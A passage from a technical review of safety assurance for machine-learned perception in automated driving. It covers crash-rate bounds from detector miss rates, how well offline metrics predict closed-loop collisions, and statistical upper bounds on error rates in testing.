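P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, *l*) × *p*^*l* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *l*), summed from *l* = 14 to *l* = 55

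With *p* at 0.067, this gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary scene. With *p* at 0.110, it gives 2.06 × 10⁻³ for a crowded one. Weighting them by the largest plausible share of each condition gives a misperception rate of

0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

or about one approach in 10,000. At top speed the car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so with a stopped car every 500 metres, one frame in 450 is the end of an approach. That makes the exposure 0.0022. Multiplying it by the misperception rate and a crash rate of 1 gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

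At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, this small per-frame limit amounts to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. Salay and colleagues don't make this conversion, but it can be checked quickly. A car that meets a stopped car every 500 metres at 40 km/h makes 80 approaches an hour, and if one in 10,000 of them may end in a crash, the limit is again 0.008 crashes an hour.

### Why the limit is so weak

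The calculation can't rule out a crash every 125 hours, mostly because of the 67 crowded frames, but it doesn't predict that rate. A car that did crash that often would be dangerous. German motorway drivers have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours, although that figure leaves out minor collisions, which the ISCaP limit includes.

A rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means three misses. With so little data the margin is larger than the measured rate itself, and the binomial formula then magnifies it. The table applies the formula to several miss rates, assuming 80 approaches an hour, all at the same rate:

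| Miss rate per frame | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 1 in 77 million | 960,000 hours |
| 5.2% (measured, ordinary) | 1 in 1.7 million | 21,000 hours |
| 6.7% (with margin, ordinary) | 1 in 87,000 | 1,100 hours |
| 11.0% (with margin, crowded) | 1 in 485 | 6 hours |
| 15.4% | 1 in 27 | 20 minutes |

In Salay and colleagues' analysis, crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving but contribute 89% of the final crash rate, even though the detector did slightly better in them than elsewhere. If they had pooled all 1,546 frames, the same method would have given one crash in about 1,200 hours. Every condition that developers analyze separately needs a decent sample of its own.

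The margin for crowded scenes should have been wider. Salay and colleagues calculated it with the normal approximation, which they consider adequate for samples of more than 30, but it is not adequate with only three misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level has an upper end of 15.4% instead of 11.0%, and the overall limit becomes one crash in about eight hours.

Other assumptions make the limit too pessimistic. A car is unlikely to meet a stopped vehicle at every intersection, and not every approach begins at top speed. The assumption that any 14 misses cause a crash has a much larger effect. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, so 14 scattered misses would not make it do so. If misses were independent, nine in a row would occur in about one in 10 million approaches at a miss rate of 11%, roughly 20,000 times less often than 14 misses in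 any order.

Assuming that misses are independent may greatly understate the risk. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a vehicle directly ahead that went undetected for 38 frames. The other assumption behind the 125 hours greatly exaggerates the risk, but the figure is a true upper limit only if the misses are independent.

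### What the arithmetic is good for

The obvious next step in the case study would be to collect more crowded frames. With 1,479 of them and the same 4.5% miss rate, the limit would improve to one crash in about 1,100 hours without any change to the detector. Until then, reducing the miss rate in ordinary scenes would help very little, because those scenes contribute only 11% of the total.

Salay and colleagues describe the limit on crashes as a risk budget that developers can divide among situations. Developers can give a left turn a larger share than a stopped car if the turn proves harder to make safe. Salay and colleagues would handle several levels of severity by running the same argument in parallel, with a separate budget for each level.

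Developers retrain detectors often, and the template also saves them from redoing the whole safety case each time. In ISCaP, the situations, patterns and test sets depend on the detector's task, not the particular detector, so developers can reuse them. After retraining, they measure the per-frame error rates again and recalculate everything that depends on those rates.

There are exceptions. If the car avoids busy roads because its detector does badly there, a better detector might change the car's route and therefore its exposure. Retraining could also leave the miss rate unchanged but make long runs of misses more likely. Unless developers also checked the linking expression, the recalculated limit would stay the same even though the car had become more dangerous.

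### Situations nobody listed

The case study covers one situation and one kind of error. It doesn't consider braking for objects that aren't there, and it assumes that the detector gets the stopped car's position and speed right whenever it finds the car. Salay and colleagues don't give the residual a value, so their final result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ plus an unknown amount.

The US road safety agency NHTSA has published a list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. Salay and colleagues suggest that if the hazard analysis covers every scenario on the list that perception errors could cause, the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the residual. They note that this assumes that data about human drivers applies to automated cars, and that it leaves out unreported crashes.

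But 0.6% is a share of crashes, and the formula takes a probability per frame. Converting it requires the total number of crashes, which the safety case is meant to establish. At the American rate of about 2 crashes per million miles for conventional vehicles, 0.6% would be one crash in about 80 million miles. That is how often human drivers have crashes that aren't on the list. An automated car might have them far more often, because it can fail in ways that people don't, such as mistaking a picture of a road on the back of a lorry for the road itself.

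The residual is added to the other terms, so improving the detector in the listed situations does not reduce it. Once the risk from those situations is low, the residual may make up most of the total risk.

### Checking the pattern in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima, two of ISCaP's designers, later tested the stopped-car pattern more thoroughly in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023). They start from the dangerous behaviour, here an interruption in braking, and work backwards through the driving software and the tracker to find which detector errors could cause it. If the exact set of errors is too complicated to describe, they use a simpler set that contains it.

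The method also accounts for severity. In one example, a car approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and has 150 frames in which to stop. With fewer than 19 missed frames, there is no collision. With 19 to 34, there may be a collision, but not one fast enough to fall in the most severe injury class. Developers can set a separate limit on the probability of each pattern of missed frames.

They then ran a complete driving system, with a lidar detector and a tracker, in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that the car could safely miss a stopped vehicle in up to 16 frames. In the simulator, they inserted runs of consecutive misses at the model's predicted worst moment, with 100 trials for each length. No trials ended in a collision with 23 misses, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The model underestimated the safe number of misses mainly because it assumed full acceleration whenever braking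 stopped, while the simulated car accelerated more gently.

Even with no collisions in 100 trials, the crash probability could be as high as about 3%, so 23 misses may not be perfectly safe. The experiment still supports the pattern much better than a calculation alone would. All 500 trials took only seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, because the model had already shown which sequences were worth testing.

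The model also reveals a gap in the earlier case study. The model predicts that 16 misses are safe, but nine of those are covered by the tracker, which must already have picked up the stopped car. If it hasn't, the model predicts that only seven misses are safe. The earlier study's own braking figures imply that a car the tracker had never picked up could be hit after about 12 missed frames, so a crash doesn't always require 14. This barely changes the result if misses are independent, since 12 in a row would be extraordinarily rare, but it could matter a great deal for a detector that fails to recognise a particular vehicle at all.

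Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that developers can limit the crash risk by limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames, but they don't calculate that probability. Putting the new threshold into the earlier formula, with the same miss rates and exposure, lowers the limit from one crash in 125 hours to one in about 240 million hours. That would be well below the target of one in 1 million to 10 million hours that Oboril and colleagues set, even though the detector misses the car ahead in one frame out of twenty. The result isn't credible, because with a threshold that high it depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent.

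### Leaving out the sequences

Oboril and colleagues avoid that assumption by counting each missed frame separately, and from their test of PointPillars they calculate one severe collision every 0.4 hours. The 17 dangerous frames in the test came from only three separate misses. Counting those three misses instead would give one collision every two hours or slightly more, before accounting for any tracker. They planned to add error duration to a later version of the model.

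In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied ISCaP to the same stopped-car situation, using the camera-based detector YOLOv5 and BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They chose the perception conditions with an algorithm rather than by hand. It sorted the images into ten groups by weather, road type, time of day and image quality. The detector was unreliable in two groups, so they excluded those conditions from the operating domain. One was clear nights on city streets with dark, low-contrast images.

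Their result was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames a second. As in the original study, they describe a tracker that needs nine misses and a crash that needs five more, but their calculation leaves out both requirements and multiplies the per-frame error rate of 23% directly by the exposure. Including the requirements wouldn't have helped, because at a miss rate of 23% the binomial formula gives 14 or more misses in about 40% of approaches.

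Salvi and colleagues also define the residual differently, as whatever is left of the permitted risk after subtracting the calculated part, and ask a human expert to judge whether the result is acceptable. The calculated part and the residual then add up to the permitted risk by definition, but this provides no evidence that crashes in unforeseen situations will fit within the residual.

Herd and colleagues' method, CUBICS, goes further in splitting by conditions. It combines conditions such as rain, wind and time of day into separate situations, and records how reliable the detector has been in each and how much evidence there is. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations. Developers can update the records with data from cars on the road. If a car can't tell whether it is raining, the method divides the observation between the wet and dry situations. A record based on 67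 frames would be shown as uncertain instead of being hidden in an average.

Herd and colleagues argue that a single statistical model of everything would be infeasible to build and prone to errors, so they don't try to calculate a crash rate for the whole car. ISCaP's results give this some support, since small changes in its assumptions move the answer from hours to millions of hours. But CUBICS covers only the component's own failures, so developers who use it need a separate argument about which failures cause crashes.

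### The rest of the car

ISCaP assumes that everything else works, which keeps the argument manageable but means that the limit may cover only a small part of the risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models cars that meet hazards at intersections. In one set of experiments, the crash risk depended mainly on how often the driving software failed after the hazard had been detected correctly and in time. Perception failures were rare enough in the model that their consequences made little difference. These failure rates were assigned, not measured, but a car with an excellent ISCaP limit could still be unsafe because its driving software fails after a correct detection.

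The argument also requires a car whose parts can be examined separately. Czarnecki and Kuwajima can trace errors backwards through a tracker and a set of driving rules because engineers wrote both and can say how each handles a missed object. Some newer systems consist mostly of neural networks that exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. In such a system, it may be impossible to tell whether the detector missed the car ahead, so there may be no miss rate to put into the formula. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave that problem to future research.

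## Do better component scores mean safer systems?

Researchers can also test the question empirically, without the tracing. They put different detectors into the same simulated car and check whether it has fewer collisions with the detectors that have better scores. The scores are offline metrics, which are computed from recorded data, where a missed pedestrian has no effect on what happens next. The collisions come from a closed-loop test, in which the car acts on the detector's output, so a missed pedestrian can end in a crash.

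Better-scoring detectors tend to crash less in these experiments. The strength of this tendency depends on the metric, the detectors being compared and the rest of the car. Even a strong tendency does not establish how often any particular car will crash.

### Sixteen detectors in one car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran the first such study of object detectors in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors of varying quality. They tested each detector in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, on the same 36 routes, which were about 1.5 km long and full of traffic. A neural network called PlanT did the planning in every test. The simulator supplied the lane position and traffic light states, so the detector only had to find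 other road users.

The usual score for a detector is average precision, which averages its precision over all levels of recall. The nuScenes Detection Score, named after a public driving dataset, combines average precision with measures of how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, heading and speed of the objects it finds. Schreier and colleagues calculated how strongly these and other metrics correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the completed share of the route by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The table shows the correlation coefficients without their signs. A coefficient of 1 means the 16 detectors lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

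| Offline metric | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, nearby objects weighted more | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average precision, adjusted for heading errors | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Change in the planned path, average | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Change in the planned path, end point | 0.653 | 0.703 |

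Plain average precision did well, considering that it gives equal weight to a car 10 metres ahead and a car 80 metres away. With only 16 detectors, the difference between 0.903 and 0.907 is too small to be meaningful, since a 95% confidence interval for either runs from about 0.74 to 0.97.

Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation with collisions but lowered the correlation with Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours defensive cars that complete less of their routes. These cars also have fewer chances to hit anything, and the collision count doesn't correct for distance driven.

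The two metrics in the bottom rows are planner-based. They measure the distance between the path the planner produces from the true positions of all the objects and the path it produces from the detected ones. They therefore ignore errors that never change the plan, which can't cause a crash. These metrics did worst, perhaps because they count a one-metre change the same whether it takes the car towards a lorry or into an empty lane, and because averaging over a whole route can hide the few moments that matter.

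Two features of the experiment probably make offline testing look better than it is. The experiment included half-trained detectors, which widened the range of quality, and almost any metric can distinguish a bad detector from a good one. Schreier and colleagues also computed the offline scores from logs of the same drives in which they counted the collisions. Developers normally use a fixed set of recordings, which doesn't contain the situations that a detector's mistakes would have led to.

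### Boxes in the wrong place

A detector of this kind draws a three-dimensional box around each object. The car brakes early if the box is two metres too close and may brake too late if it is two metres too far away, but most metrics penalise both errors equally. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a metric that instead requires the box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no further away than the object really is.

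The distance part of the score is the true distance divided by the estimated distance, capped at 1. For a lorry 20 metres ahead, a box at 22 metres scores 0.91 and a box at 18 metres scores 1. A detector could get full marks by placing every box just in front of the bumper, but the car would then never move. Liao and colleagues therefore intended the metric to complement accuracy metrics instead of replacing them.

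In 2022 they had not yet tested whether a better score meant a safer car. They later compared it with collision rates in a closed-loop simulation, and Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report the results. Mean average precision, which averages over types of object, had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate. The nuScenes Detection Score had 0.806, and an equal mix of that score and the new metric had 0.925. (The 2026 paper's formula for the distance part has "max" where the 2022 paper has "min". As printed, it would reward boxes that are too close and never penalise those that are too far away.)

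Schreier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.903 for average precision, so the two studies disagree about how good the standard metric is. Some of the gap could be chance, because even with 16 detectors in each study, a gap this large would arise about one time in nine if the true correlations were equal. The studies may also have measured different versions of the metric. Liao and colleagues noted in 2022 that average precision has more than ten variants. Schreier and colleagues counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by 70%, whereas the nuScenes version uses the distance between the two boxes' centres.

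The type of sensor may also matter. Schreier and colleagues tested only lidar detectors. Lidar measures distance directly, while a camera system has to infer it, so boxes at the wrong distance are a bigger problem with cameras. A metric that ignores the direction of the error loses less information when the errors are small. Separating these explanations would require testing both sets of detectors in the same simulated car.

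The 2026 paper also tests whether training with safety in mind reduces collisions. Liao and colleagues used SparseDrive, a single model that detects objects and plans a path, and changed its training so that the near side of each object counted more than the far side. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a reduction of nearly 30%, averaged over ten training runs. The model planned paths for recorded nuScenes scenes rather than driving in closed loop, and a plan counted as a collision if it ran into the recorded position of something else. The model's nuScenes Detection Score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer who chose between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions.

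### Which errors count

Position is only one way to decide which errors matter. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that approaches a junction and fails to detect another car coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. F1 counts every object equally, so a detector that finds seven out of eight vehicles with no false alarms scores 0.93, whichever vehicle it misses.

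Their own object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 in the same 28 frames. It multiplies two numbers for each missed object. The first, criticality, depends on how soon the two vehicles would collide, or how close they would come. It is nearly 1 if the collision is a second away, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and nearly 0 at four seconds. The second is the likely severity of the injuries, which they take from statistical models of real accidents. The worst miss in a scene then gets 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, so that many good detections can't outweigh it.

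*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier metric from the same research group, which uses safety distances instead. A missed object is critical if it would come closer than the RSS distance in roughly the time the car needs to stop. The metric multiplies the frame's score by zero if the resulting crash would probably kill someone, and by 0.75 if it would cause only minor injuries. Volk and colleagues cautiously assume that cars that ought to stop at a red light might drive through it, so the score depends on an assumption about other drivers as well as on the detector.

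*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* asks how hard the car would have to brake to avoid each missed object, and how much speed it would lose to each object that isn't there. By these measures, between 65% and 93% of the errors in its tests fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The results for cars in the nuScenes data show how much depends on the type of error:

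| System | Phantom cars | Speed lost to them, total (m/s) | Missed cars | Braking they would require, total (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

Of the three systems, BEVFusion is by far the best at avoiding phantom cars and the worst at avoiding missed ones. All three ran at the same confidence threshold, and a different threshold might change the order. The order does change with the dataset. AB3DMOT loses more speed to phantom cars than CenterPoint does on nuScenes, but less than half as much as CenterPoint on Argoverse 2.

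Deciding which objects are on a collision course is also difficult. About 90% of the missed cars that this method rated as critical in the nuScenes data were outside the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres, because its collision check ignores lanes. That check classed 98% of all missed objects as possible collisions. A stricter check, which assumes that vehicles continue their current motion, classed only 2% that way, but it could overlook a car that is about to turn.

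ISCaP's risk-aware metric makes the same kind of selection, but separately for each driving situation and to calculate a crash rate. The scores from Gamerdinger, Volk and their colleagues run from 0 to 1 and come with labels, such as "high risk of fatality" for scores up to 0.2 in *EPSM*. Neither paper compares the scores with how often cars crash in closed-loop tests. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their metric on 159 simulated accidents, using artificial sensors whose errors they could control, and showed that it responds to dangerous misses. The tests don't show that a car with a score of 0.9 crashes less often than one with 0.8, and Gamerdinger and colleagues say the metric can't guarantee a vehicle's safety.

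### Whole driving models

Many newer cars have no separate detector to score, because one network goes from camera images to a planned path. Developers have usually scored these models by displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. This score can be badly misleading. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a small network that matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes even though its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration, so it could not have detected a pedestrian.

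Wang and colleagues examined whether a newer benchmark, NAVSIM, does better. In NAVSIM, the model plans four seconds of driving in a recorded scene. The benchmark checks the plan for collisions, near misses, leaving the road, comfort and progress, and combines the results into one score. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA where the traffic reacts. They used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores.

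| Offline metric | Models | Rank correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM combined score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |

The figure for displacement error has the expected sign, since a smaller error should go with a higher score, but it could easily be due to chance. Seven models are also too few to rule out a strong correlation. Individual comparisons are discouraging, though. For example, the model in *iPad* (2025) has a larger displacement error than the older UniAD (0.97 metres against 0.73) but a higher Driving Score (65 against 46).

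The collision part of NAVSIM predicts little, but all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it, so the scores barely separate them. SafeDrive has the best collision score but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation between the two scores rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say their scoring rules keep slow driving out of the Driving Score, so this explanation is doubtful.

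Driving Score is also a poor measure of safety. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5, so a car that hits someone and finishes the route gets the same score as one that safely completes half the route and stops. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying just two parts of the NAVSIM score, progress and staying on the road, gave the same 0.90 correlation with Driving Score as the full NAVSIM score. So a metric can predict Driving Score very well without counting collisions.

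*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) studied 82 versions of one model, TransFuser, on the same CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used. The versions differed in their image-processing networks, sensors and training time, and some had a random 10% to 30% of the network switched off. Two older metrics based on steering errors had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with Driving Score. Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors in scenes where the model was uncertain. This raised the correlation to 0.69 when they measured uncertainty by how much the model's answers varied across runs with different parts switched off, and to 0.80 when they measured it by comparing several models. They optimised weights in the metric, so some of the improvement may come from fitting.

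The NAVSIM score's correlation was below 0.69 in this experiment, although it reached 0.90 across the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared. Aich and colleagues suggest that the score relies on assumptions about other traffic that don't hold in CARLA. When they also tested their own metric on a large remote-controlled car in a pedestrian area, the plain error in steering and speed correlated better with Driving Score than the uncertainty-weighted version did.

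### From a ranking to a crash rate

Suppose three detectors score 60, 70 and 80, and cars using them have 30, 20 and 10 collisions per million kilometres. The correlation is perfect, and it would still be perfect if those collisions happened every hundred kilometres, because a correlation coefficient has no units. A safety goal requires collisions per kilometre to be below some number. The correlation can support the claim that the third detector is the safest of the three, but not that the third car meets that goal.

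Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper includes an attempt to get from one to the other. They start with a junction that has about 11 collisions a year and assume that automated cars would halve this to 5.48. They then estimate how many more collisions the cars would avoid if roadside sensors improved their detection score by 7.5 points:

collisions avoided = correlation × (spread of collisions ÷ spread of scores) × improvement in score

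With a correlation of 0.8, a spread of 2.34 in collisions and a typical spread of 5 in benchmark scores, the formula gives 2.81 collisions avoided a year, or 51%. But the formula needs the spread in collision rates between cars with better and worse detectors. The 2.34 is the square root of 5.48, and it measures how much the number of collisions at one junction would vary from year to year by luck.

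This produces strange results. If the same calculation covers ten years instead of one, the reduction falls from 51% to 16%. If automated cars already avoided 90% of collisions instead of half, the formula would predict a negative number of collisions at the junction. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and call the result an initial estimate. A valid version would need measured collision rates for the cars in question, which would make the correlation largely unnecessary.

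The closed-loop tests don't supply such rates. In the experiment by Schreier and colleagues, each detector drove at most 54 km. Even if a detector had no collisions in that distance, its true collision rate could be as high as one every 18 km, at 95% confidence. The roads in these tests are also much more dangerous than real ones, because researchers fill them with heavy traffic or staged emergencies to produce enough collisions to count.

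*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares five ways of choosing which parts of a camera image to run a detector on. It uses 155 of the Bench2Drive routes, and preventable collisions were rare even though every route requires the car to brake for someone. The five versions had 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 such collisions in 465 runs each. The difference between 2 and 8 could be due to chance, so these results barely establish a ranking. The routes are about 150 metres long, so 2 collisions in 465 runs is about one every 35 km, but that rate would apply only to a road with an emergency every 150 metres. The paper says the experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety.

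A ranking may not hold for another car either. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and they warn that a different one might rely on different information about the objects. Their car also ignored any object that its tracker hadn't followed for four consecutive frames, so a false detection lasting a single frame could never make it brake. In a car without that filter, false detections would matter more, and a detector that produced many could fall in the ranking even though its score stayed the same.

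Offline metrics seem to rank detectors most reliably when the detectors are versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, in which offline error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of models but not across different designs. This suits developers checking whether the latest version of their detector is an improvement. Schreier and colleagues needed three days to test one detector in the simulator but only about four minutes to compute the offline metrics, so it makes sense to use the metrics to choose which detectors to simulate. A developer with a limit of one collision per million hours still has to find out whether the best detector meets it.

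## What does a measured error rate show about errors in use?

A developer who measures a 5% miss rate on 1,500 test frames wants to draw a conclusion about the millions of frames the car will process later. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found in experiments that single figures for common metrics tend to overstate a model's performance. The usual remedy is to claim an upper bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate.

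### From a count of failures to a bound

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If a detector fails on a share *p* of approaches, and the approaches are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. A detector with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in the test. That is a weaker statement than "there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*", which also requires an assumption, made before the test, about which rates were likely.

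In the stationary-obstacle example, the car could fail on at most one approach in 1,000. To support that with a clean test, the developers need 3,000 approaches. Each failure they see raises the number:

| Failures seen | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Approaches needed to show 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

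For the runway signs, where the limit was two failures in 10,000, the developers would need 15,000 signs without a failure. For the motorway limit of one severe miss in 200,000 hours, they would need 600,000 hours without a severe miss. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% would roughly triple both requirements, because the multiplier rises from 3 to 9.2.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses a less demanding target. Its example component detects stop signs, and testing must show with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them. The component passes if it has fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 test images that all contain a stop sign, so the measured miss rate has to be below 0.15% to support a claim of 0.2%.

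### When the bound holds

The mathematics covers only the luck of the draw. Everything else that could separate the test from real use needs its own evidence.

The test inputs have to match the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in real use. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog. If fog makes up 1% of the test, the measured rate will be about 1.2%, but on a coast where fog makes up 10% of the driving, the real rate will be 2.9%. Collecting more images in the same proportions would narrow the uncertainty around 1.2% without bringing the estimate closer to 2.9%. The best evidence of the profile comes from records of actual driving, including "shadow mode", in which the component runs in ordinary cars without controlling anything. Recorded data often have the wrong proportions on purpose. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021)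 point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that developers usually balance their training data across categories, because they want the model to do well on all of them and may not know the profile yet.

The labels also have to be right. Developers can estimate how many are wrong by having several people label the same images. Kläs and colleagues warn that these errors may not cancel out, because images that are hard for people to classify are often hard for the model too. They therefore assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a real miss, and add the label error rate to the measured miss rate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the stop-sign component passes only with fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. If two in 1,000 are wrong, the label error rate alone reaches the 0.2% limit, and the component can't pass however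 many images are tested.

As with the runway signs, frames from the same approach aren't independent samples. If a test finds no failures in 3,000 frames but the frames come from 100 approaches, the developers may have only 100 independent trials. That would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would support. Developers can guard against this mistake by recording which drive and which object each frame belongs to, and counting drives and objects instead of frames.

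The team must not have used the test images at any stage of development either. If a team tries 20 versions of a detector on one test set, and each version is just short of the requirement, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at 95% confidence.

A bound also applies only to the version of the component the developers tested. After retraining, they must start the count again unless they can show that the old results still apply. The world also changes, as when countries redesign their signs or new kinds of vehicle appear. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) therefore argues for updating confidence in a safety argument while the system is in use.

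Finally, random testing provides little evidence about how often a component will fail when people are trying to make it fail. If one in a million possible images of a stop sign fools the detector, a random test on 100,000 images has a 90% chance of finding none of them, but a vandal with a sticker needs only one. The relevant evidence comes from deliberately searching for such images, and even a long search that finds none doesn't yield a failure rate.

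### A recall of 65%, and fog

In their paper on CUBICS, Herd and colleagues show how much a single figure can conceal even when the sample is large. They trained the YOLOv12 detector on the BDD100K driving images and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found. They then sorted the same results by weather and time of day. The table shows some of their counts, with the 95% intervals that follow from them:

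| Situation | People found | People missed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% | 8–45% |

The detector did far worse in fog at dawn or dusk, but only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in those conditions. Overall recall would have been 65.4% if the detector had found all 22 and 65.3% if it had found none. The narrow interval in the top row also makes the data look plentiful, when there is hardly any for fog. Even the interval for fog may be too narrow, since the 22 people could come from just a few images.

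For each situation, CUBICS gives an expected recall and an uncertainty between 0 and 1. It calculates expected recall by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the real results. For fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall is 25% and the uncertainty is 0.08, while the uncertainty for clear days is 0.0005. The imaginary results dominate when there are very few real ones and hardly matter when there are thousands. For example, the validation images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives that situation an expected recall of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67.

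Herd and colleagues recommend a better model when recall and uncertainty are both low, and more testing when recall is adequate but uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which is odd, because 25% recall is not adequate and even the top of the interval is well below the recall on clear days. Their advice to keep the car out of such conditions or collect more data there first is sensible whichever group the fog belongs in.

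CUBICS can also recombine the situations, weighting each by how common it is. The result is again 65.3%, because the weights come from the same images, but it is as uncertain as an estimate based on about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The interval therefore widens from 0.6 percentage points either side to nearly 3. The combined figure still doesn't show the problem with fog. To estimate recall in a foggier region, developers would have to use weights from that region.

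All of this depends on sorting the images correctly. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into other groups and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't create false precision. But their own formula suggests that the mistakes can create false precision in the smallest groups. Moving just 1% of the clear-day results into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the expected recall for that group from 25% to 51% and cut its uncertainty from 0.08 to 0.03.

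They acknowledge several other limits. Misses may cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. Old results count as much as new ones, so the records would be slow to show that a detector had got worse. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, most of which would have little data. Situations that nobody thought to define have no record.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

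Dong and colleagues divide the inputs much more finely. Their cells are so small that each should contain only slight variations on one input, all with the same correct label. The model's overall failure rate is then a weighted sum over the cells:

failure rate = Σ (chance that the next input falls in the cell × share of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong)

The first factor comes from the operational profile, which is estimated by smoothing a set of recorded inputs. The second is estimated by generating random inputs within the cell and counting the wrong answers. This tests robustness, or whether the model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, but it also requires the answer to be right, because a classifier that labels everything "dog" is perfectly robust even where the label is wrong.

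The advantage is that each recorded input yields many test inputs. The disadvantage is that the method may underestimate the failure rate. In the paper's simplest example, a model sorts points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. With 62,500 cells, the method estimates a failure rate of 0.49%, but the model got 1.8% of the test points wrong. For a second set of points, with sparser training data, the estimate is 0.83% and the test error is 8%. If the test points follow the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity, and the method's estimates are far too low.

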